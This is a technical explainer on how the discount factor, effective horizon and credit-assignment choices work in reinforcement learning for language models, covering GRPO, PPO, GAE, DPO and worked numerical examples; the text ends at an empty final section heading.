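# Discount factors and effective horizons in reinforcement learning for language models

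## Rewards, returns and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the outcomes of its actions with numbers called rewards, then making the actions that led to high rewards more likely. AI developers apply it to large language models that can already write fluent text, to make them better at answering questions, solving mathematical problems, writing software and operating other programs. Many of these tasks take a long series of actions before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a value below 1 makes later rewards count less. It is usually slightly below 1 in older work on games and robots, but exactly 1 in most reinforcement learning for language models. The value of γ used in training does not by itself determine how far ahead the trained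 model plans.

### One step of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. After pretraining, it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows a pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continuing with unrelated scraps of web pages.

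Reinforcement learning starts from such a model, usually after some further training on example answers. In each step, the training system draws a batch of prompts, and the model writes one or more attempts at each. A scorer gives every attempt a number, called the reward. The scorer may be a second model that predicts human preferences, or a program that checks whether the answer is correct or the code runs. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. The cycle repeats with the updated model, often for thousands of batches.

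Lambert writes the core of the update as

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. The gradient term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and Ψ is a score for how well the action turned out. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative. A discount factor affects a language model almost entirely by changing Ψ.

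The model is called a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Many training setups include a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began.

### Episodes and returns

An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task during training, from the prompt until the attempt stops and is scored. For a mathematics problem, the episode may be a single long answer. For a model that uses tools, it consists of *turns*, each a full model output followed by a reply from a user, a tool or some other environment.

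Episodes vary widely in length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, reports that a single answer can take from about 500 tokens for school mathematics to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Tasks with tools typically take from 10 to over 100 turns, and one reported setup for repairing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In both settings, the reward is usually a *terminal reward*, a single number given at the end of the episode. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding how much each action contributed to that reward.

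The *return* is what training tries to raise. Counted from step t, it is the sum of that step's reward and all later ones in the episode, each multiplied by its discount:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … = Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ

A reward that arrives k steps later is therefore multiplied by γᵏ. The return can also be written recursively as Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the current reward plus γ times the return from the next step. If the only reward is a terminal reward of size R, n steps away, the return is γⁿR. The return equals the immediate reward when γ = 0 and is *undiscounted* when γ = 1, meaning that a reward counts the same whenever it arrives in the episode.

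The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for discounting. In a task that never ends, even modest rewards can add up to an infinite total, which leaves no sensible way to compare two policies. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the total stays finite, and the standard procedures for computing the best policy provably converge. This reason has little force for a language model whose episode stops after a finite number of tokens. The other common reason is noise, since a reward far in the future depends on many things besides the action in question. This reason applies to finite episodes as well.

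### How many steps ahead a discount reaches

A policy that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), the same as the undiscounted return from 1/(1−γ) steps. This number is the *effective horizon*, which roughly measures how many steps ahead rewards still contribute meaningfully to the return. The half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(γ), is the number of steps after which a reward's weight has halved.

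| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 steps | about 13.5 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | about 693 steps |

When γ is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the effective horizon. Halving the gap between γ and 1 doubles the horizon, and raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by ten.

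Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. For γ close to 1, a reward at that distance keeps about 37% of its weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a horizon that contains all but a chosen share ε of the total weight. For ordinary discounting, this is log ε / log γ steps, rounded up. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life. Setting it to 5% with γ = 0.99 gives about 300 steps, three times the figure in the table, so two people can quote quite different horizons for the same discount factor simply because they use different cut-offs.

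The definition of a step also matters. Designers can treat one token, one turn or one whole response as a step. A hundred steps cover about a paragraph if each step is a token, but can cover an entire software project if each step is a turn.

Suppose a policy can take either a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 after ten steps. The later reward is worth 3γ¹⁰ now, so waiting gives the higher return only if γ is above (1/3)^(1/10), or about 0.896. At γ = 0.85, the later reward is worth only 0.59, and the policy with the highest return takes the 1. At γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 1.80, and the policy with the highest return waits. The threshold depends on the size of the later reward as well as the delay. If the later reward is 1.1 instead of 3, waiting gives the higher return only if γ exceeds about 0.9905, an effective horizon of about 105 steps.

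A higher γ does not always favour the option with the large delayed reward. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch pays 10 immediately, while the right branch pays nothing, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily for the right branch to be worth more than 10. Above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain.

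### Advantages, critics and groups

A raw return is a poor guide to whether an action was good. On an easy prompt nearly every attempt scores well, and on a hard one nearly every attempt fails, whatever the model does at any particular step. Training algorithms therefore compare the return with a reference value. The *advantage* of an action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy is followed, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if action a is taken first and the policy is followed after that. Neither is known exactly, and the main algorithms estimate Q(s, a) − V(s) in different ways.

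One way is to train a *critic*, a second model that predicts the return from a partial episode. Its predictions yield an error for each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose γ is 1, the reward for success is 1, and no reward arrives at this step. If the critic estimates the expected return as 0.4 before the action and 0.7 after it, then δₜ is 0.3. The action therefore looks good long before the episode ends, although the critic's estimates may be wrong.

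Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, dealt with this by blending predictions with observed rewards. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) adds up the errors from the current step onwards, with a second parameter λ (lambda), also between 0 and 1, that shrinks the later ones:

Âₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ

At λ = 0 only the first error remains, so the estimate depends on the critic's predictions before and after a single step. This estimate has little noise but is biased by the critic's mistakes. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the observed discounted return minus V(sₜ), which is noisy but free of bias from a poor critic. Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that most often uses GAE with language models, and it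 also limits how far one update can move the probability of an action.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage comes from comparing its reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

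If two of four attempts are correct, and correct attempts score 1 and incorrect ones 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the incorrect ones −1. In the usual version, with one score per attempt, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Neither γ nor λ appears in the formula, and the first token gets as much credit as the last, as it would under γ = 1. This is crude because, as Zhang points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

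### Three meanings of "horizon"

Writers on reinforcement learning use the word "horizon" for at least three different spans.

The span of an objective is the range of steps over which a reward still adds noticeably to the return. When γ is below 1, the effective horizon measures this span. When γ = 1, the span extends to the end of the episode, however long that is, and no further, because later events add nothing to the return.

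The learning algorithm passes credit from a reward back to earlier actions over some span of steps. Schulman and colleagues deliberately separated this span from the objective. They wanted to maximize the undiscounted total reward and used γ only as a setting of the algorithm. A discount discards effects that appear much more than 1/(1−γ) steps after an action, which reduces noise but biases the estimate whenever those effects are real, no matter how good the critic is. The λ parameter shortens the span further, to roughly 1/(1−γλ) steps, so γ = 1 with λ = 0.95 gives a direct span of about 20 steps even in an episode of thousands. Credit for anything later has to come through the critic, and most of it is lost unless the critic's prediction rises as soon as a good move is made.

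In their experiments, a simulated two-legged walker had episodes of up to 2,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and its score was the total reward over the whole episode. The best results came with γ between 0.99 and 0.995, which limited credit to about one or two seconds, far shorter than a full episode.

The *planning horizon*, by contrast, is how far ahead the trained model actually takes consequences into account when it acts. Samiei and colleagues write that the discount factor determines the "effective planning horizon". This is close to true for their agents, which start with no knowledge and pick actions from a table of learned discounted values, so they have no other source of foresight. A language model is first pretrained on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about people working towards distant goals, so its planning horizon could exceed the effective horizon of its reinforcement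 learning. It could also be shorter, if the objective counts distant rewards but the algorithm doesn't link them to the actions that led to them.

All three spans appear in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's paper on a system that learned to beat champion players of a team video game. The paper calculates the horizon as 1/(1−γ) times the length of a step, 0.133 seconds, and reports 180 seconds for γ = 0.9993. It defines this horizon as the game time over which the agent's future rewards add up, then uses it as a proxy for how far credit assignment reaches. The researchers also resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons. Its win rate against the starting version rose, with diminishing gains, up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. They concluded that the system could learn to maximize rewards that far ahead.

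This is good evidence that a longer objective made a better player and that credit could be assigned over long delays, but it is weaker evidence about planning. A habit can bring a benefit ten minutes later even if the player forecasts nothing, and win rates do not distinguish a habit from a plan. The researchers started from a skilled agent because they expected long-horizon planning in skilled agents and not in untrained ones, so they were already assuming that γ alone does not produce planning.

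The "time horizon" in reports of AI progress is a fourth quantity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time humans typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. It therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is not the time the model spends on them.

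## Theory: a response as one action, many tokens or many turns

How much a discount matters depends on what counts as a step. Suppose a user asks a model that has a calculator, "What is 23 × 17, plus 9?" In its first turn, the model uses 5 tokens to send 23 × 17 to the calculator, which returns 391. In its second turn, the model uses 6 tokens to write that the answer is 400. A program then checks the answer and gives a reward of 1. Researchers have four ways of turning such an exchange into a decision problem, and this one has 1, 2 or 11 steps depending on which they choose.

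### Four framings of one dialogue

The simplest framing is a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem with one situation, one action and one reward. The state is everything the model has read, the action is its complete response, and the episode ends there. Because a bandit covers only one response, it can train the final answer in the example, with the question and the calculator's result as the state, but the calculator call would need its own reward. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) traces this framing back to machine translation systems that learned from user feedback, with a whole translated sentence as one action.

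A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and each action affects the next state. In the token-level version, every token is an action. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the state as the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the transition appends the new token. The last token earns the reward for the whole response, and every other token earns 0. They call this an "undiscounted indefinite-horizon" problem, meaning that γ is 1 and the number of steps varies between responses, although a cap on response length ensures that the episode ends.

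In the turn-level MDP, an action is everything the model writes in one turn. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the full history plus the latest message from the user or tool. Transitions now depend on things the model doesn't control, such as what a tool returns. The main distinction in *SeeUPO* (2026) is between single-turn tasks, which it treats as bandits, and multi-turn tasks, which it treats as standard MDPs with real changes in the environment.

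The last framing again has a single step, in which the state is the opening prompt and the action is the entire interaction, including tool replies. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* that GRPO implicitly uses this framing when applied to tasks with tools.

| Framing | State | Action | Transition | Reward | Steps in the example |
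|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | Everything before the response | The whole response | None | 1 for a correct answer | 1 (final answer only) |
| Token-level MDP | All text so far | The next token | Appends the token, plus 391 after the first turn | 0 for ten tokens, then 1 | 11 |
| Turn-level MDP | All text before the turn | All tokens of the turn | Appends the turn and the calculator's reply | 0, then 1 | 2 |
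| Whole interaction | The opening question | Both turns | None | 1 for a correct answer | 1 |

### When tokens and whole responses give the same update

For a single response with one reward at the end, the bandit and the token-level MDP look very different but lead to the same training update when γ = 1. Let R be the reward, T the number of tokens, yₜ the token at position t, and sₜ the prompt plus the tokens before it. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the response y to the prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

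log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

The bandit has one action, the whole response, and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by R:

R · ∇ log π(y | x) = R · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

The token-level MDP multiplies each token's gradient by the return from that token onwards:

Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ), where Gₜ = γᵀ⁻ᵗR

At γ = 1, every Gₜ equals R, so the two expressions are equal for each sampled response and therefore on average. They remain equal after subtracting the same reference value from R in both. If the six-token answer scores 1 and the reference value is 0.5, both framings multiply all six gradients by 0.5.

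Jang (2026) made this comparison in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* to correct an earlier remark that treating tokens as separate actions makes the update noisier. The noise can grow with the square of the length under either framing, because the variance of a sum over T tokens includes a term for every pair of tokens. The six-token answer has 15 pairs, and a response of 1,000 tokens has about half a million.

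The same argument applies to several turns. The probability of the whole dialogue includes the probability that the calculator returns 391, but that probability doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it adds nothing to the gradient. Training code therefore ignores tool output when it computes the update. With one final reward and γ = 1, the token-level, turn-level and whole-interaction framings all give the same plain policy-gradient update, even when the environment's replies are random.

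### What separates the framings

The equality no longer holds when the discount is below 1. With γ = 0.9 per token, the first token of the calculator call has a return of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while the last token of the answer has a return of 1. With γ = 0.9 per turn, every token of the call gets 0.9 and every token of the answer gets 1. In a long response, a per-token discount leaves the early tokens with almost no return. Even at γ = 0.99, the first of 1,000 tokens gets about 0.004% of the final reward. Discounting has no effect in the one-step framings because the reward comes immediately after the only action.

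*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact gradient of the discounted return as seen from the prompt. This gradient contains an extra factor of γᵗ⁻¹ for the token at position t. If the only reward, R, comes at the end, this factor combines with γᵀ⁻ᵗ to give γᵀ⁻¹R for every token. The exact discounted objective is therefore equivalent to a bandit whose reward is smaller for longer responses. Standard formulas for REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient algorithm) and GAE leave out the extra factor, so in practice a discount also gives earlier tokens smaller returns than later ones.

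Intermediate rewards have a milder effect. If a scorer gave points to individual tokens, a bandit method would multiply every token's gradient by the total, whereas a token-level method would count only the points that come after each token. At γ = 1 both give the same update on average, because a token cannot affect points the response has already earned. Jang's correction relies on leaving those points out, which makes each token's credit less noisy. Many setups already have per-token rewards, because they apply the KL penalty at every token and add the response's score only at the last one.

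A learned critic also separates the framings if λ is below 1, because its errors in judging unfinished responses then bias the update.

Developers often train on responses from a slightly different version of the model, and correct for the mismatch using the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions assign to each token. Correcting a whole response means multiplying the ratios for all its tokens. If each ratio were 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000, so a few responses could dominate the update. Correcting each token separately avoids this, but Han and Hu show that it optimizes a substitute objective. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes this substitute as a first-order approximation to the whole-response objective, accurate only while the two versions of the model stay close.

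### Why multi-turn GRPO fixes γ at 1

GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting state. This is easy when an episode is one response. When an episode has several turns, comparing attempts fairly at every turn would require new attempts from every state the model reaches, and those attempts would branch again. Eight attempts at each of ten turns would produce 8¹⁰, or about a billion, complete dialogues. Developers therefore usually compare whole interactions that start from the same prompt and assign each one a single advantage.

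*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for language models, points out that treating a multi-turn interaction as one action "effectively fixes the discount factor" at 1. A single action has no later step for γ to act on, so a correct answer after 20 turns earns the same reward as one after two. Developers can still encourage speed by subtracting from the score for each extra turn or by limiting the number of turns. Liu and colleagues report that earlier users of GRPO set such limits.

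The same choice removes per-turn credit. Suppose the scorer in the calculator example now gives 1 for a correct calculator call and 0.8 for a correct final answer. In attempt A, the model makes a correct call but answers wrongly, for a total of 1. In attempt B, it makes a faulty call but works out the right answer itself, for a total of 0.8. If these two attempts form the group, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1. Training then raises the probability of A's wrong final answer and lowers that of B's correct one. *MJ* (2026) identifies the general problem that rewards from before a turn can influence the update to that turn.

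Such errors tend to cancel out over many attempts because, as with tokens, a later turn cannot affect earlier rewards. Whole-interaction credit therefore adds noise more than it systematically pushes the model towards wrong answers. The noise can still be harmful. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) shows that routine turns add variance to the update even though they contribute nothing to the expected signal.

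Liu and colleagues found that GRPO did reasonably well on three single-turn reasoning tasks but fell short in number-guessing and Sudoku games with rewards at each turn. Their alternative computes a separate discounted return for every turn and standardizes these returns across the whole batch. It works with any γ and needs no critic, but unlike GRPO, it doesn't compare attempts at the same task, so a turn can look good just because the task was easy.

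Li and colleagues used a critic instead, and argued that it should evaluate turns rather than tokens. Each transition within a response adds one token, but a transition between responses can add a whole page of tool output. They argued that this mixture pulls the critic's estimates towards an average and makes its advantages less accurate. In their tests on a simulated online shop and a box-pushing puzzle, GRPO training often collapsed, while PPO was more stable and did best with turns as the actions.

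### Do partial responses need modelling?

Most of the theoretical dispute concerns single responses. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that there is no need to model partial responses when people judge only finished ones. Each token changes the context deterministically, and the only real reward comes at the end. The MDP therefore reduces to a bandit with a starting state and a final state, and developers can drop the critic.

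The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the results with reference responses. In the table, RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The "vanilla" policy gradient treats each token as an action and learns a baseline value for every partial response.

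| Method | Action | Win rate, summaries (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | Response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The most informative comparison is between REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient, which differ by 0.3 to 3 percentage points. Modelling partial responses brought no benefit, though differences this small are weak evidence that it did harm. PPO did much worse, but its dialogue responses with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, so something besides the choice of action may have gone wrong in that run. In a separate test, PPO earned less reward the further λ fell below 1, which suggests that the critic's predictions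 were hurting performance. Ahmadian and colleagues used contexts of 512 tokens and did not study intermediate rewards, so their result does not establish whether the same holds for long tasks with tools.

He and colleagues defended response-level rewards on different grounds. They rejected the assumption that intermediate tokens earn no reward, noting that a reader can usually grasp the point of a response well before its last word. They then proved that training doesn't require knowing the reward for each token. After any given token, the average score over all the ways the model might complete the response equals the reward earned before that token plus the expected reward from that token onward. The earlier reward doesn't depend on the token, so it drops out of the average update, leaving exactly the credit the token should receive.

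The theorem holds for any γ, but only if the score for the whole response equals the discounted sum of the true token rewards. A scorer that ignores length generally breaks this condition when γ is below 1. The theorem also guarantees only that the estimate is right on average, and doesn't limit how many samples an accurate estimate needs. He and colleagues still consider partial responses relevant. Their algorithm estimates the value of partial responses by sampling extra completions from them, and they conjecture that PPO's critic gives it an advantage over GRPO and RLOO.

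Other researchers see more use in token-level structure. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that a single score for the whole response barely distinguishes good tokens from bad ones, which makes training unstable. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can learn token-level credit from judgements of whole responses. It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. DPO's inventors had derived it as a bandit method, and *From r to Q* rederives it in the token-level MDP.

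Their argument starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy π* has the form

π*(a | s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β)

Q*(s, a) is the expected total future reward, including penalties, if the model writes token a in state s and continues optimally. V*(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model converts its next-token scores, called logits, into probabilities with a formula of the same form, so its logits can serve as Q* values. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each reward function in the token-level MDP corresponds to exactly one such Q-function, and concluded that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward.

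They then rearranged the equation to express reward in terms of probabilities. When they added up the rewards of a complete response, the values of the intermediate states cancelled:

Σₜ rₜ = V*(s₀) + β Σₜ log [π*(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)]

Here π_ref is the reference model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so V*(s₀) is the same for both and cancels, leaving the original DPO loss. Each term in the second sum acts as a reward for one token, positive if training has made that token more likely than under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues also found that searching for high-probability responses from a DPO-trained model improved its output.

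The derivation assumes that transitions are deterministic, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model based on the difference in total reward, and that there is no discount. Earlier derivations of the same link between rewards and Q-functions required γ below 1. Because it assumes deterministic transitions, the derivation does not extend directly to dialogues with unpredictable tool replies.

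The Q-function reading describes what a language model's probabilities can represent, but it does not show whether or how far the model looks ahead. Even a model with random weights has logits that match some reward function, because the reward function is worked out backwards from the model's own outputs.

Token-level credit learned this way is also ambiguous, because moving reward from a late token to an early one leaves the total unchanged, and judgements of finished responses cannot be used to tell the two versions apart. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) makes the related objection that a preference model for whole responses does not capture preferences between partial ones. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) extends the token-level view with a training method based on estimates of the value of individual tokens.

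In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) used the implicit token rewards for further training. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization, trains a model with DPO, uses that model to give every token a reward, and then runs PPO on those rewards. They proved that a theoretical version of the method can find a nearly optimal policy from a limited amount of data, assuming human preferences follow the sum of token rewards. In experiments, the method beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of responses to user requests. It matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data.

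He and colleagues asked whether such gains come from the token-level structure or from extra information in the added model. By the formula above, if the DPO model were exactly optimal, its token rewards would add up to the original reward for the response minus a constant for the prompt. At γ = 1, the new rewards would rank complete responses just as before, and any benefit would have to come from faster, less noisy learning. But a real DPO model is imperfect, and may also have learned things from the preference data that the original reward model missed. We can't tell these explanations apart from the benchmark gains alone.

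The two camps disagree about how to estimate credit, but neither gives a reason to discount. Ahmadian and colleagues used γ = 1, the formulas in Rafailov and colleagues and in Zhong and colleagues sum undiscounted token rewards, and the theorem in He and colleagues gives no reason to prefer a particular γ. According to Jang, AI companies score whole answers anyway for practical reasons, because helpfulness and correctness are usually properties of the finished answer and nobody has a reliable way to score single tokens.

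### Does a horizon mean anything with one final reward?

An older exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how easily these framings cause confusion. In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist discussed a 2020 OpenAI paper, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, in which researchers trained a model with one score per finished summary. The blogger suggested that people could mark individual tokens instead. In "Paris, the capital of Canada", the annotator would mark "Canada" as wrong.

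A commenter described this as the same method with a horizon of 1. The blogger replied that OpenAI's method had no horizon as such, because its episodes had a fixed duration and the only reward came at the end. The commenter disagreed, defining a horizon as the number of steps over which the algorithm must assign credit, which for OpenAI's method was the length of the text. The blogger thought an adjustable horizon made sense only with intermediate rewards, because with a single final reward, a horizon shorter than the episode would just set the value of the earliest steps to zero.

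By "horizon", the commenter meant how far back the algorithm passes credit, while the blogger meant the span set by the timing of the rewards. They agreed that if OpenAI cut the horizon to 1 and changed nothing else, the model would behave like the original one until the last token, which would get credit for the entire reward. This is because the earlier tokens would have no reward to outweigh the KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

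The blogger's argument is sound for a hard cut-off in episodes of fixed length. But a language model's own output usually determines when a response ends. With γ below 1, the same final score is discounted more after a long response than after a short one, so discounting can change which response training favours even when there is only one reward.

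## Theory: what a discount changes about the best policy

The discount factor γ is part of the definition of the return, so changing it can change which policy is best. The effect depends on when rewards arrive. If they arrive throughout the episode, a lower γ gives earlier rewards more weight relative to later ones. If the only reward comes at the end, there is no earlier reward to weigh against it, so a lower γ mainly favours policies that finish sooner.

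### Rewards along the way

When a scorer rates every turn, a language model can face the choice described earlier between a small reward now and a larger one later. Suppose a user makes a vague request at the start of a three-turn conversation. The model can answer straight away and earn 0.6 on each turn, or it can ask a clarifying question, which earns 0.2, and then earn 0.9 on each of the other two turns. Asking gives up 0.4 now and gains 0.3 on each later turn, so it gives the higher return only if 0.3γ + 0.3γ² exceeds 0.4, which requires γ above about 0.76. Below that, the best policy is to answer straight away, although asking earns more in total (2.0 against 1.8).

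The best policy at γ = 1 is by definition the one with the highest total undiscounted reward. If developers care only about that total, lowering γ cannot improve the best policy, but it may make a good policy easier to learn.

### A single reward at the end

Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the reward arrives at the last step, τ. Counted from the first step, the discounted objective is

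J = E[γ^(τ−1) · success]

where "success" is 1 or 0 and E is the average over attempts. If every attempt has the same length, the discount multiplies every policy's success rate by the same constant. Any γ above 0 then ranks policies exactly as γ = 1 does.

A short effective horizon doesn't by itself make the best policy neglect a distant reward. At γ = 0.95, a reward 99 turns away keeps only about 0.6% of its value, but a policy that pursues it still has a higher return than one that earns nothing. The training signal does become weaker. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, point out that with sparse rewards and γ below 1, the advantage of any single action decays exponentially with the distance to the goal. With a KL penalty at every token, the distant reward must also outweigh the penalties at nearby steps. If the discounted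 reward is small enough, the best policy stays close to the reference model to avoid those penalties.

Discounting can change how policies rank when they take different numbers of steps. Suppose a model can follow a 20-turn plan that succeeds 90% of the time or a 10-turn plan that succeeds 60% of the time. Their expected returns from the first turn are 0.9γ¹⁹ and 0.6γ⁹.

| γ per turn | 10-turn plan | 20-turn plan | Higher return |
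|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.378 | 0.340 | 10-turn |
| 0.97 | 0.456 | 0.505 | 20-turn |
| 0.99 | 0.548 | 0.744 | 20-turn |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 20-turn |

The long plan has the higher discounted return when γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.6/0.9, or γ is above about 0.960. This threshold depends on the number of extra turns and the ratio of the two success rates, so an effective horizon that covers the whole plan doesn't guarantee that the plan is best. At γ = 0.95, for example, the effective horizon is 20 turns, as long as the longer plan, but the short plan is still better.

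The effect of discounting also depends on how failures are scored. If a failure scores 0, slow and quick failures are equally bad. If it scores −1, discounting shrinks the penalty for late failures, so a policy that is likely to fail does better by stalling. A fixed penalty for every token has the opposite effect. Because it applies to failed attempts as well as successful ones, it rewards giving up early on a hopeless task.

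### The length tax

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the return lost to extra turns a *length tax* and derives its size. Suppose the model inserts a turn that changes nothing, such as rereading a file, after turn p of an episode. For any turn t up to and including p, the return is the discounted sum of rewards from turn t to turn p, plus D, the discounted value of all rewards after turn p.

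Before the insertion: Gₜ = (rewards from t to p) + D

After the insertion: Gₜ = (rewards from t to p) + γD

Inserting an idle turn after turn p delays every later reward by one turn, so each picks up one more factor of γ. This lowers the return from turn p by (1−γ)D, where D is the discounted value of those later rewards before the insertion. At γ = 0.95, each inserted turn reduces the credit of earlier turns by 5% of the value still to come, and at γ = 1 it has no effect. With only a terminal reward, D is the entire return, so ten idle turns cut earlier credit to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its original value. Later turns keep their full credit because they are no further from the reward than before.

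Discounting reduces the return by the same factor for each extra turn, whether or not the turn is useful. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success and could spend one more turn checking its work. At γ = 0.95, the check raises the expected return only if it lifts the chance of success above 0.80/0.95, or 84.2%. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 80.8%.

Ma and colleagues also calculated the credit in real training attempts, using groups in which every attempt at a task had succeeded. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups, depending on model size. At γ = 1, the figure for the same attempts was between 5% and 16%. Discounting therefore trained the models to favor shorter attempts even when every attempt had succeeded. The discounted models also completed fewer tasks.

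### Success first, shortness second

A preference for shorter plans does no harm if it only decides between equally reliable ones. Suppose the model has a third plan, which takes 15 turns and succeeds 90% of the time, as the 20-turn plan does. The 15-turn plan beats the 20-turn plan at every γ between 0 and 1, and it beats the 10-turn plan when γ is above about 0.922. Above that value, the best plan is therefore the shorter of the two most reliable plans.

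A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is best for every γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that earn 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest achievable success rate and, among policies with that success rate, the shortest successful attempts on average.

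The proof expands the objective around γ = 1. Let ε = 1 − γ, let p be the policy's success rate, and let L be the average number of steps in its successful attempts. A success at step τ is worth (1−ε)^(τ−1), which is close to 1 − (τ−1)ε when ε is small. Averaging over attempts gives

J = p · [1 − ε(L − 1)] + remainder

If H is the maximum number of steps, the remainder is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)ε² in size. The length term shrinks to 0 with ε, so any difference in p eventually outweighs any difference in length. If two policies have the same p, the length term determines which is better.

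For the 15-turn plan at γ = 0.99, the formula without the remainder gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.14) = 0.774, and the exact value is 0.782. The approximation is much worse over thousands of tokens. With H = 4,000, the bound on the remainder is about 0.08 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 it is about 8, which makes the bound useless for a return between 0 and 1.

When γ is further below 1, average length alone is not enough to rank equally reliable policies. At γ = 0.95, a policy that always succeeds on turn 11 has a return of 0.60. A policy that succeeds on turn 1 half the time and on turn 21 the other half has the same average length but a return of 0.68. A discount therefore favours variable lengths as well as short ones.

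### Why no single discount is always safe

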